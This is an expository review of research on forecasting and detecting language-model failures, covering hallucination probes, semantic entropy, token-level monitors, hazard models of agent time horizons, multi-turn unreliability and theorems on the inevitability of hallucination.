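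These results reverse the ranking in the 2024 study, where a probe on the model's final activations scored 0.69, below semantic entropy. The type of text explains part of the difference. On short trivia answers by Llama-3.1-8B, Obeso and colleagues found that the plain probe scored 0.92 and semantic entropy 0.91. On long text, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long text. Semantic entropy avoids this mismatch because it needs no labeled examples for training. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports further gains from replacing the probe's single weighted sum with a small neural network.

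An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of true entities, the best probes from Obeso and colleagues catch about 70% of the false ones. In an answer with 100 names and dates, 20 of them false, the probe would flag 14 of the false ones, miss the other 6, and wrongly flag 8 true ones. The researchers also tried having Llama-3.3-70B stop and decline to answer whenever the probe's score passed a threshold. Reducing errors meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers, and they judge the method too unreliable for real products.

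Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, their labeling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the entities they had not changed.

The Curie error is a hard case for this approach because Vienna is a real city and only its link to her death is false. Obeso and colleagues name false relations like this one as their main limitation, although their labels sometimes cover a whole phrase when no single name is wrong.

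These probes are also designed for detection rather than early warning. The training data labels the tokens of a false name as positive and the ordinary words before it as negative. Part of the training therefore penalizes the probe for a high score on "She died in", where an early warning would have to come.

A probe trained on one model could also be used to detect errors in text written by another, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. In that test, the probe's input was the internal state of a model reading the finished text, not the state of the model that wrote it. Much of what the probe detects may therefore be a mismatch between the text and what the reading model has learned about the world, and that mismatch exists only after the false words have been written.

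### An alarm about one token from the error

*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026) describes a monitor that measures how much the model's state changes direction from one layer to the next. For each pair of adjacent layers, it computes one minus the cosine of the angle between their states, which is 0 when the direction stays the same and grows as the direction changes. A small network combines these values with a summary of all the layers and the change since the previous token to produce a risk score for every token.

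The score crossed the alarm threshold of 0.70 within an average of 1.2 ± 0.4 tokens of the start of a factual error. Stopping there would have prevented an average of 18.4 further tokens from being generated. The reported results are for Llama-3-8B, which ran about 1% slower. In the same comparison, semantic entropy with five samples took five times as long as ordinary generation.

Badu calls this early warning but doesn't state whether the alarm comes before or after the onset. In the only example, the score rises near "Zurich" in "The capital of France is Zurich", which suggests that the monitor reacts to the error itself. If so, the lead is about +1, and the alarm detects the error instead of predicting it.

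Detecting an error quickly is still useful. In the Curie answer, an alarm one token after "Vienna" would come at "where", before the model invents the hospital. If the software held back the last few tokens, it could delete "Vienna" before the reader saw it, return to "She died in" and sample again. At temperature zero it would also have to block "Vienna", or the model would produce the same token again.

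Such an alarm can't predict at the start of an answer how much of it will be sound. The monitor also missed 32% of the tokens in false entities, and 28% of the tokens it flagged were not part of a false entity.

The evidence for this monitor is weak. It comes from a single-author preprint, in which the monitor's AUROC on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, was 0.755, against 0.741 for semantic entropy. The comparison uses the 15% of questions held back for testing, about 123, and Badu gives no margin of error. Badu also claims that the monitor loses less than 3.5 percentage points when moved to other models and tasks, but the accompanying table includes a loss of 4.3.

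### Signs in the prompt

A monitor could warn of a failure before it happened if the sign were already present when the model finished reading the prompt. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, looked for such a sign by training probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict what the model would eventually do. In one task, Llama-3.1-8B had to explain its reasoning about a multiple-choice question before picking an option, and the probe had to predict that option before the explanation began.

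The probe makes a prediction only when its confidence reaches a set threshold. Otherwise, the model answers as usual. Ashok and May used separate examples to find the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions were right. That accuracy carries over to new prompts only if they resemble those examples.

The probe could make predictions far more often for some behaviors than for others. On a set of malicious and harmless requests, it predicted whether the model would refuse or comply in 83% of cases, and was right more than 90% of the time. For questions that may have no answer, it made predictions on 44% of one set and 15% of another. It could also predict some failures to follow a required format. When distinguishing confident answers from unconfident ones, it typically made predictions on only about 4% of cases.

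The probe did little better than guessing at predicting wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Ashok and May suggest that a simple probe can't reveal a property that the model doesn't have a way to detect. The model's state after the prompt can already contain a decision to refuse, but an error can't show up there in the same way if nothing inside the model marks it as an error. Their probes were also less accurate for longer outputs, where a good answer has more room to turn bad.

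Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, report a weak but positive result for predicting hallucinations with a score based on an analogy with quantum mechanics, where certain pairs of quantities can't both have a narrow spread. Zhang and colleagues derive a similar limit for a network's inputs and its sensitivity to them. They argue that hallucinations become more likely when a prompt constrains the model too little, leaving many continuations open.

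To compute the score, the software passes the prompt through the model and measures how well the model predicts each of its tokens. It then works backward to find how a small change to each number in the prompt's input vectors would affect that error. This gives a second list of numbers, the gradient. With $\bar{x}$ for the input numbers and $\bar{p}$ for the gradient, each after subtracting its average, the score is

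$$c = \frac{|\bar{x} \cdot \bar{p}|}{\|\bar{x}\|\,\|\bar{p}\|}$$

The score is close to 1 when the two lists align and close to 0 when they are unrelated, so a low score should mean a high risk. Computing it takes one backward pass through the model per prompt, without sampling or a trained probe.

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on DeepSeek-Coder-7B with 500 university-level mathematics problems. Five other language models judged whether each solution contained confident but false reasoning. On the problems where all five agreed, the score had an AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.79), so the prompt carries some information about whether the model will fail in this way.

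The test gives much less support to the theory behind the score. A simpler measure, the average gap between the model's leading token scores on the prompt, reached an AUROC of 0.685. The model's average prediction error on the prompt reached 0.35, which is worse than chance, but reversing it, so that prompts the model finds easy to predict count as risky, would give 0.65. The reversed measure would need to be confirmed on new problems, since the choice of direction comes from these results. Still, two measures that take little compute and don't use the theory come close to the score derived from it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their score is only a stand-in for the quantity in their theorem.

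The two studies of prompts don't necessarily conflict. Ashok and May studied wrong choices between given options, while Zhang and colleagues studied faulty reasoning in open problems. A model's state could reflect how hard a problem is without reflecting which option is correct.

A score computed from the prompt estimates how likely an answer is to fail. If the score is well calibrated, its average over many prompts would also forecast how often failures occur. It doesn't indicate when in the answer a failure will occur, because it is a single number, the same whether the error comes at the tenth token or the thousandth.

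### Errors without disagreement

Suppose the model had thoroughly learned the wrong fact about Curie and scored "Vienna" 6 points higher than "France". At temperature 1, it would write "France" only 0.25% of the time. In about 98% of cases, all ten answers would be "Vienna", the semantic entropy would be zero, and the monitor would report no problem. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, and write that it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

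High-certainty hallucinations aren't rare. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) studied hallucinations on questions the models could answer correctly in other circumstances, and found that 10% to 40% of them passed the threshold for certainty. With Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) found more of these hallucinations when sampling at temperature 0.5 than at 1, so the results of a monitor that relies on disagreement between samples depend partly on the temperature its operator chooses.

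Farquhar and colleagues argued that arbitrary errors appear to be a main part of the problem, since semantic entropy beat methods that can also detect other kinds. That may have been true of the models they tested, but it may not stay true. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors can't be detected by looking for disagreement between samples.

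Tan and colleagues then tested several monitors on each kind of error. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Monitor | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's own verdict on its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on other questions (TriviaQA) | 0.91 | 0.73 |
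| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on SciQ, plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The low figure for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. If an error counts as self-consistent only when every sample agrees, its entropy will be close to zero, and some correct answers will vary more. The probe results are more informative. They also fall but stay well above chance, so the activations contain some sign of an error even when 16 answers agree. But these probes had an advantage because Tan and colleagues trained them specifically on self-consistent errors. A probe trained on an ordinary mixture might do worse.

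Signs of uncertainty can also remain in the next-token probabilities. With a gap of 6 points, the chance of "France" is small but not zero, and the entropy is 0.017. Ten samples would usually miss this, but a program that reads the probabilities directly would detect it. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested the idea on answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 0.95. Agreement among samples barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B. Entropy at the final layer did better, at 0.69 and 0.73. These scores show that a sign exists, but they are too low for a monitor to rely on.

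Another response is to vary the question instead of repeating it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that some errors disappear when the question is reworded, while others return under any wording. Rewording could expose an error that looks stable only because every sample used the same prompt. The paper uses "confabulation" only for the errors that return every time, which is almost the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by it.

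The largest improvement in the table comes from adding a second model. Different models tend to make self-consistent errors on different questions. Llama-3.1-70B made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read each answer, trained a probe on its activations, and combined that probe's score with the original probe's. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a second model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.825 to between 0.836 and 0.845, and one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879.

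A small second model probably helps because it makes different mistakes. A much larger one may simply have learned more facts, which would make the method closer to fact-checking than to detecting signs that the first model is failing. When Qwen2.5-72B was the second model, the best combination gave no weight to the activations of the model that made the error.

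## The view that failure rates can be forecast but the moment cannot

A light bulb maker can estimate how many bulbs in a thousand will burn out within a year, but not which one will burn out next. On the statistical view, language model failures also begin at random, and a forecaster can learn only the hazard, which is the chance that a failure begins at the next step if none has begun yet. A step can be a token, a sentence, a turn in a conversation or one stage of a longer task.

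Measuring a hazard means counting only the outputs that are still sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers go wrong in their first sentence and another 38 in their second. The hazard is 5% at the first sentence and 38/950, or 4%, at the second. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this method to agents, which are language models that act over many steps, for example by running programs. It follows each agent for up to 20 steps and records the first step at which the agent takes the action that counts as a failure. It then fits the hazard $h_i(t)$ of agent $i$ at step $t$:

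$$\ln\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + X_i \cdot \beta$$

Here $X_i$ describes the agent and the test conditions, and $\beta$ holds their weights. Each step has its own constant $\alpha_t$, so the hazard can rise or fall as the episode goes on.

### A constant hazard

The simplest assumption is that the hazard $h$ is the same at every step. The chance of getting through $n$ steps without a failure is then

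$$S(n) = (1-h)^n$$

Setting this to one half gives the half-life, $\ln 0.5 / \ln(1-h)$. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes 100 steps 37% of the time and has a half-life of 69 steps. At 99.5%, it completes 100 steps 61% of the time and has a half-life of 138 steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the half-life, so a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly improve the model's chance of finishing a long task.

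Knowing the hazard exactly isn't enough to predict closely when a failure will begin. With a constant hazard of 1% per step, the chance that the failure begins at step $t$ is $0.99^{t-1} \times 0.01$, so no single step has more than a 1% chance of being the onset. The middle 80% of failures begin between step 11 and step 230. The forecast doesn't improve as the output grows, because a model that has completed 200 steps without failing is as likely to fail at the next step as it was at the first.

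Someone who doesn't know the next prompt can treat the failure as random even at temperature zero, where there is no sampling and the prompt fixes the answer apart from rounding effects. The hazard then describes how failures vary across prompts.

Real hazards vary from token to token. In the Curie answer, the hazard is close to zero while the model writes "She died in" and jumps to 27% at the next token, where it might write "Vienna" instead of "France". A constant hazard averages over safe and dangerous positions. A forecaster who could tell these positions apart could better predict when a failure will occur, and builders of probes are trying to do this. The two views therefore differ on how far any available information can narrow the likely point of failure to a few tokens.

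### Half-lives for AI agents

The best-known data on how success falls with task length come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and compared each agent's success with the time skilled people needed for the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the fitted curve gives it an even chance of success. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) stresses that the horizon isn't how long an agent can work on its own.

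In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that a constant hazard explains these results. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute that the task would take a person, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

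Ord's explanation was that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one fails the whole task. This would also mean that agents rarely recover from their mistakes. He claimed only that the constant-hazard model was roughly right for METR's tasks, and he pointed out that people don't fit it. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would put it at about 6% on tasks of twelve hours, but it was still above 20%. People may be better at repairing failed subtasks, or the data may mix people of different abilities.

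### The 80% test

A constant hazard makes a prediction that anyone can check. If $T_{50}$ is the half-life, the chance of success at length $t$ is $2^{-t/T_{50}}$. Setting this to 0.8 gives

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} = 0.32$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues report that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, so most ratios were below the prediction.

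The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons grew with later models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, but Ord noted that its performance at 80% reliability was only average. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth as long.

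Part of this gap comes from the way METR fits its curve. METR models the chance of success on a task of length $t$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is then $T_{50} \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, so the ratio depends only on the slope. A slope of 1 gives 0.25, and the ratio for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a slope of about 0.6.

Several things can make the fitted slope too shallow:

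- The curve assumes near-certain success on very short tasks. When an agent fails a few of them anyway, the fit has to flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.
- The human times are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. Mislabeled lengths blur the curve.
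- Until March 3, 2026, METR's software included a penalty on steep slopes. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons.

METR also tried to correct for the noise in human times. Using four different curves, it got corrected ratios between 0.17 and 0.20 for Opus 4.6. METR warns against relying on these numbers because the correction extrapolates from data with extra noise to data with none. Based on these numbers, the fit appears to account for much of the gap, but the corrected ratios are still well below 0.32.

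Differences between tasks could explain the rest. Suppose half the tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10,000 minutes. The agent's overall success rate falls to 80% at 7.4 minutes, because it is already failing many hard tasks, and to 50% at 76 minutes, when it fails nearly all the hard tasks and almost none of the easy ones. The ratio of the two times is 0.10, even though each task's hazard is constant.

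The other possibility is that the hazard really falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) tested this on METR's data with the Weibull curve, which engineers use for machine parts:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

The scale $s$ sets how long the agent typically lasts. The hazard falls over time if the shape $k$ is below 1, stays constant if $k$ is 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1. The ratio of the two horizons is $0.32^{1/k}$.

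| Shape k | Hazard during the task | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | falls quickly | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | falls | 0.15 |
| 1 | constant | 0.32 |
| 2 | rises | 0.57 |

A rising hazard therefore makes the ratio larger, so it can't explain the low ratios unless something else outweighs it. Hamilton's estimate of $k$ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Because of this result, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

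### What repeated runs add

Ord may have given up the constant hazard too soon. His 2025 paper had warned in a footnote that mixing easy and hard tasks would make the overall hazard appear to fall. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that if tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty in any way at all, a curve like METR's with a slope of 0.8 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these cases, because all three can produce exactly the same curve.

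Running an agent twice on the same task can separate them. In Zhao's model, task $i$ multiplies a shared cumulative hazard $(t/s)^k$ by its own difficulty $Z_i$, so the chance of success is $e^{-Z_i (t/s)^k}$. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of this, $e^{-2Z_i (t/s)^k}$. Doubling the exponent has the same effect as making the task $2^{1/k}$ times as long, so $k$ can be calculated from the horizontal distance between the curves for single and double success, plotted against task length.

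At the 50% horizon, with a slope of 0.8, two runs would both succeed 33% of the time if $k$ is 0.8, 36% if it is 1 and 43% if it is 2. Runs agree more under a rising hazard because the tasks must then differ more from one another to produce the same overall curve.

Repeated runs of an agent on the same task often have the same result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks average 50%, two runs on the same task both succeed at least 42% of the time, compared with 25% if every task had a 50% success rate. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that 83% of the sets of runs by one agent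 on one task in METR's data had a unanimous result, while about 60% would be expected if runs were independent.

When Zhao applied the test to METR's data, no model showed a clearly falling hazard. For the five leading models on the original suite, the results pointed to a $k$ above 1, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault. The results were less stable on the newer suite, where nine of ten leading models had a $k$ clearly above 1 in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

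This undermines the claim that hazards fall, but it doesn't establish that they rise. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, AI assistants did much of the derivation, and METR's data can't verify its assumptions. The paper also offers another reading of a high $k$, that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Deciding between the two readings would take an experiment that observes the same task at several lengths. METR's data only record whether each run passed, not when it went wrong.

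Repeated runs of the same task often agree, so an agent with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks will almost always succeed or almost always fail at many of them. Someone who has seen the agent attempt a task several times can therefore forecast the next attempt much better than they could from that rate alone, but they still can't say when a failed attempt will go wrong.

Even failure rates become uncertain at high reliability. If a model's 50% horizon is 12 hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while METR's curve, with the slope that matches Opus 4.6's ratio, gives about 20 seconds. Ord found that the Weibull curve fits the data about as well as METR's curve but gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

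The 80% horizon also depends on the definition of success. Moss's February 2026 post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes an agent's success on a typical task of a given length from its average success over all tasks of that length. According to Zhao, the choice between these two measures changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

At the upper end, METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

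### Errors that lead to more errors

METR's tasks vary in difficulty as well as length, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) avoided much of this problem by giving the model the plan and all the knowledge the task required. The model only had to carry out a long series of simple steps, so a failure couldn't come from a missing fact or a bad plan.

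"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" reports that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when the text before it contains its own earlier mistakes, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. The difficulty of handling a long text doesn't fully explain this increase. Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect and allowed it to complete much longer tasks in a single turn.

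Self-conditioning breaks the assumption of independent steps, but it doesn't necessarily change when the first error occurs. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake, and a 5% chance after that. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is still 37%, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1%, but the average number of errors is about 2.5 instead of 1. Averaged over many runs, the error rate climbs from 1% at the first step to about 3.5% at the hundredth, which an observer might mistake for an effect of length itself.

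How self-conditioning affects the timing of failure depends on what counts as failure. If one wrong step ruins the output, self-conditioning only makes a bad output worse. If the output can tolerate a few small errors, each one raises the hazard of a serious failure, and a monitor that counts them could provide some warning.

Conversations also make models less consistent. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) compared models given a complete instruction in one message with models given an incomplete instruction and then the rest over several turns. It separated aptitude, how well a model does in its better runs, from unreliability, the gap between its best and worst runs on the same instruction.

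In the multi-turn setting, the best and worst runs differed by 50 percentage points on average. *SeDT* (2026), a later paper, summarizes the change from one turn to many as a 16% drop in aptitude and a 112% rise in unreliability. The models therefore lost mostly consistency, since they could often still do the task but did not do it on every run. With complete instructions, the more capable models tended to be more reliable, but in long conversations all the models were about equally unreliable.

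This spread is evidence for the statistical view, because the same model and the same instruction produced both good and bad conversations. A formula that used only the instruction couldn't have told them apart. But the failures weren't entirely random. Laban and colleagues identify four causes:

- The model proposes a full answer too early and fills the gaps with assumptions.
- It relies too much on its own earlier wrong answers.
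- It gives too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to those between.
- It writes overly long answers, which probably introduce further assumptions.

All four leave traces in the conversation before the final answer. A premature answer in the second turn, for example, is a reason to expect a failure later. The hazard therefore depends on the conversation's history, and a forecast that uses this history should do better than one based on the average.

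A failure rate measured on single questions may also underestimate how often a model fails in conversations. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of clinical questions, presenting the possible answers one after another instead of all at once. Accuracy and how often models held back when the suggested answers were wrong both fell by up to 30% on average, and by 65% for some models. Models that had at first declined to answer later switched to correct and incorrect suggestions at almost the same rate.

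### Predicting success from a task's demands

Human time is only one measure of difficulty, and a task can be quick for a person but hard for a model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each task with 18 scales. Each scale measures how much of one ability the task demands, starting at zero with no upper limit. A written rubric defines the levels, so people can check the ratings.

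The researchers use the demand levels of a set of test questions and a model's results on them to estimate how high a level the model can handle on each scale. They then train an assessor, a separate program that predicts from a new question's demand levels whether the model will answer it correctly. They report high predictive power, including on new tasks and benchmarks. The ratings also include how hard the answer is to guess, because a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck.

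This approach addresses the mixture problem in METR's data. Two tasks that each take a person an hour can have very different demands, and the assessor can give them different chances of success. But its forecast, like a risk score computed from the prompt, doesn't show where in the answer an error will occur.

### Extrapolating to rare failures

Some failures are too rare to show up in testing. If one query in 100,000 is dangerous, a test of 1,000 queries will include none 99% of the time. But a product that gets a million queries will almost certainly get at least one that is dangerous.

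In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) try to forecast rare outputs from a small set of test queries. For each query, they measure the probability that the model produces a particular output, such as a harmful keyword. Nearly all these probabilities are low. Among the highest ones, they estimate how quickly queries become rarer as the probability rises, then extrapolate to probabilities higher than any in the test. The method could forecast how often queries would exceed a risk threshold even when no test query had done so.

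The forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. A log-normal curve, a common choice for skewed data, moderately underestimated the most extreme risks and therefore severely underestimated the frequency of dangerous queries. A method based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use for floods and storms, was much more accurate.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same theory to forecast the worst query a product will encounter. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries whose risk is at or below a threshold $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ queries exceeds the threshold is

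$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

This is the constant-hazard formula with queries in place of steps. It has the same weakness, since it assumes each new query is drawn independently from the same source as the test queries. Someone who deliberately searches for a dangerous prompt breaks that assumption, and the real risk could then be much higher than the forecast.

### Facts that appear once in the training data

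Researchers can also estimate a failure rate from the training data, without testing the model. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derives a minimum hallucination rate from how often facts appear in that data.

The argument begins with the missing mass, the chance that the next factual statement drawn from the same source as the training data is one the data don't contain. Nobody can observe this directly, but the Good-Turing method estimates it from the statements that occur exactly once. Suppose the training data consist of 10,000 factual statements, and 2,000 of them occur exactly once. A statement removed at random would be missing from the remaining data only if it was one of those 2,000, which has a 20% chance. The Good-Turing method therefore estimates the missing mass at about 20%.

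Suppose the model is calibrated, meaning here that its probabilities match how often statements of each kind occur in the source. It must then give about 20% of its probability to statements that were not in its training data. Some of these are true, but the model cannot distinguish them from the false ones. If false ones outnumber true ones by 100 to 1, nearly all of the 20% goes to false statements, so the model hallucinates about 20% of the time.

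*Innovation* (2026) explains that this result assumes that unseen statements are about equally likely to be true, given the training data, and that true facts are rare among plausible statements. The bound also weakens as the training data grow relative to the number of unseen statements, and beyond a certain size its basic version provides no guarantee.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues extended the analysis to models that answer prompts. They argue that the standard training objectives lead to errors even if the training data contain none, and that this also applies to models that reason or search for information. To illustrate this, they asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None gave the correct title or year.

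The bound is most useful for comparing kinds of facts. Titles of obscure dissertations tend to appear once or not at all in training data, so a model should invent them often. Marie Curie's death in France appears in many texts, so the bound wouldn't explain why a model answered "Vienna". The bound also doesn't give the failure rate of a finished product. A model that declined every question would never hallucinate, but it wouldn't be calibrated in this sense. Developers can therefore push the rate below the bound by training a model to admit ignorance, though it will then also decline some questions it would have answered correctly.

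## The view that onset cannot be predicted

The minimum hallucination rate in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies only to calibrated models. Other researchers have proved that every language model, calibrated or not, must make some errors. The most sceptical view is that errors are inevitable and nobody can predict where they will begin. Its defenders can cite theorems and the erratic behavior of real systems.

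### Errors that every model must make

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) studies a simplified world in which every prompt has exactly one correct answer. A function $f$ gives that answer, and some computer program can compute it in finite time. The model is also a program, and it answers every prompt. It counts as hallucinating if, however much it is trained on correct answers, it still gets at least one prompt wrong.

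To follow the proof, we can number the prompts 0, 1, 2 and so on. We can number the models the same way, counting a model as new after each training example. The table shows invented answers from the first three models.

| | Prompt 0 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

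The proof defines the correct answer to each prompt as something other than the answer in bold. Model 0 is then wrong about prompt 0, model 1 about prompt 1, and so on down the diagonal, so every model in the list makes an error. Georg Cantor used the same technique in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

If answers can be longer than "yes" or "no", the correct answer to a prompt can differ from the answers of many models at once. Xu and colleagues use this to show that each model answers infinitely many prompts incorrectly. The proof also works for a single model, so a model can't eliminate all its errors by checking its own work.

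The proof defines the correct answers based on the models' outputs. It shows that any set of models would fail in some possible world, but not that ours is that world. Xu and colleagues connect the theorem to practice through tasks that take more time than any existing model has, such as listing every string of $n$ letters made from a and b. The theorem also doesn't cover models that look up outside information. In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Wang, Shi and colleagues give a later proof that hallucination is inevitable and propose such retrieval as an "escape route".

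Errors that must occur can still be easy to foresee. The proof itself locates them, because it shows that model 7 is wrong about prompt 7. Failure on the listing task is just as predictable. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 letters over a two-letter alphabet, so a model that can write at most 100,000 tokens can't finish the list if each string takes at least one token. A user can work out before the model starts that the output will fail by the time it reaches the limit.

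*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) argues, in reply to the theorem, that an infinite number of errors can be a very small share of what users see. Suppose the chance that a user's prompt has exactly $n$ words is $1/2^n$, and a model fails on every prompt longer than 20 words. The model fails on infinitely many possible prompts, but fewer than one in a million of the prompts users send are that long.

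### Learning to detect errors from correct statements

Detecting an error should be easier than predicting it, because a detector can read the finished text. A proof that detection is impossible would therefore be strong evidence that prediction is impossible too. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove that detection is impossible for detectors that learn only from correct statements.

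The detector receives true statements one at a time, in an order that an adversary chooses, and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. After each true statement, it outputs a verdict on whether the model ever produces a false one. It succeeds if all its verdicts are correct from some point on. It has no deadline for reaching that point and no limit on computing power.

An example shows why this can be impossible. Suppose a model generates the claim that every house on an endless street is occupied. Either this is true, or only the first $n$ houses are occupied, for some unknown $n$. The detector receives reports of occupied houses but never of empty ones.

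The adversary repeats "House 1 is occupied" until the detector guesses that the model is wrong. If the detector never does, it fails, because the truth could be that only house 1 is occupied, which would make the model wrong. If it does, the adversary does the same with house 2, then house 3, and so on. If this goes on forever, every house is occupied and the model was right, so the detector fails because it has guessed that the model was wrong infinitely many times.

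By the general theorem, detection from correct statements is possible if and only if the detector could use those statements to identify the true world among the possible worlds. One direction is simple to prove because a program that has identified the true world can check the model's statements against it.

The other half assumes that a detector exists and treats each possible world as a list of statements. As true statements arrive, each one rules out the lists that lack it. Lists that contain all the true statements and some false ones remain, but the detector eventually flags them when each list is treated as a model's output. Eventually, the first list that passes both tests is the true world. Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 when such identification is possible, and few collections of possible worlds meet her conditions.

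One example in the paper is mistaken, though the theorem doesn't depend on it. In the example, the true statements are the multiples of a hidden number, and Karbasi and colleagues write that no detector can succeed. A detector can succeed by guessing that the hidden number is the smallest number seen so far, because the hidden number is its own smallest multiple and will eventually appear.

Detection becomes possible if the detector also receives false statements labeled as false. If house 12 is empty, the detector eventually receives "house 12 is occupied" labeled as false, checks whether the model makes that claim, and catches the error. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for any collection of possible worlds that can be numbered. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on labeled errors, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to them. Semantic entropy uses no such labels,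 but it is meant only to do better than chance, and the theorem rules out only a guarantee of eventually being right every time.

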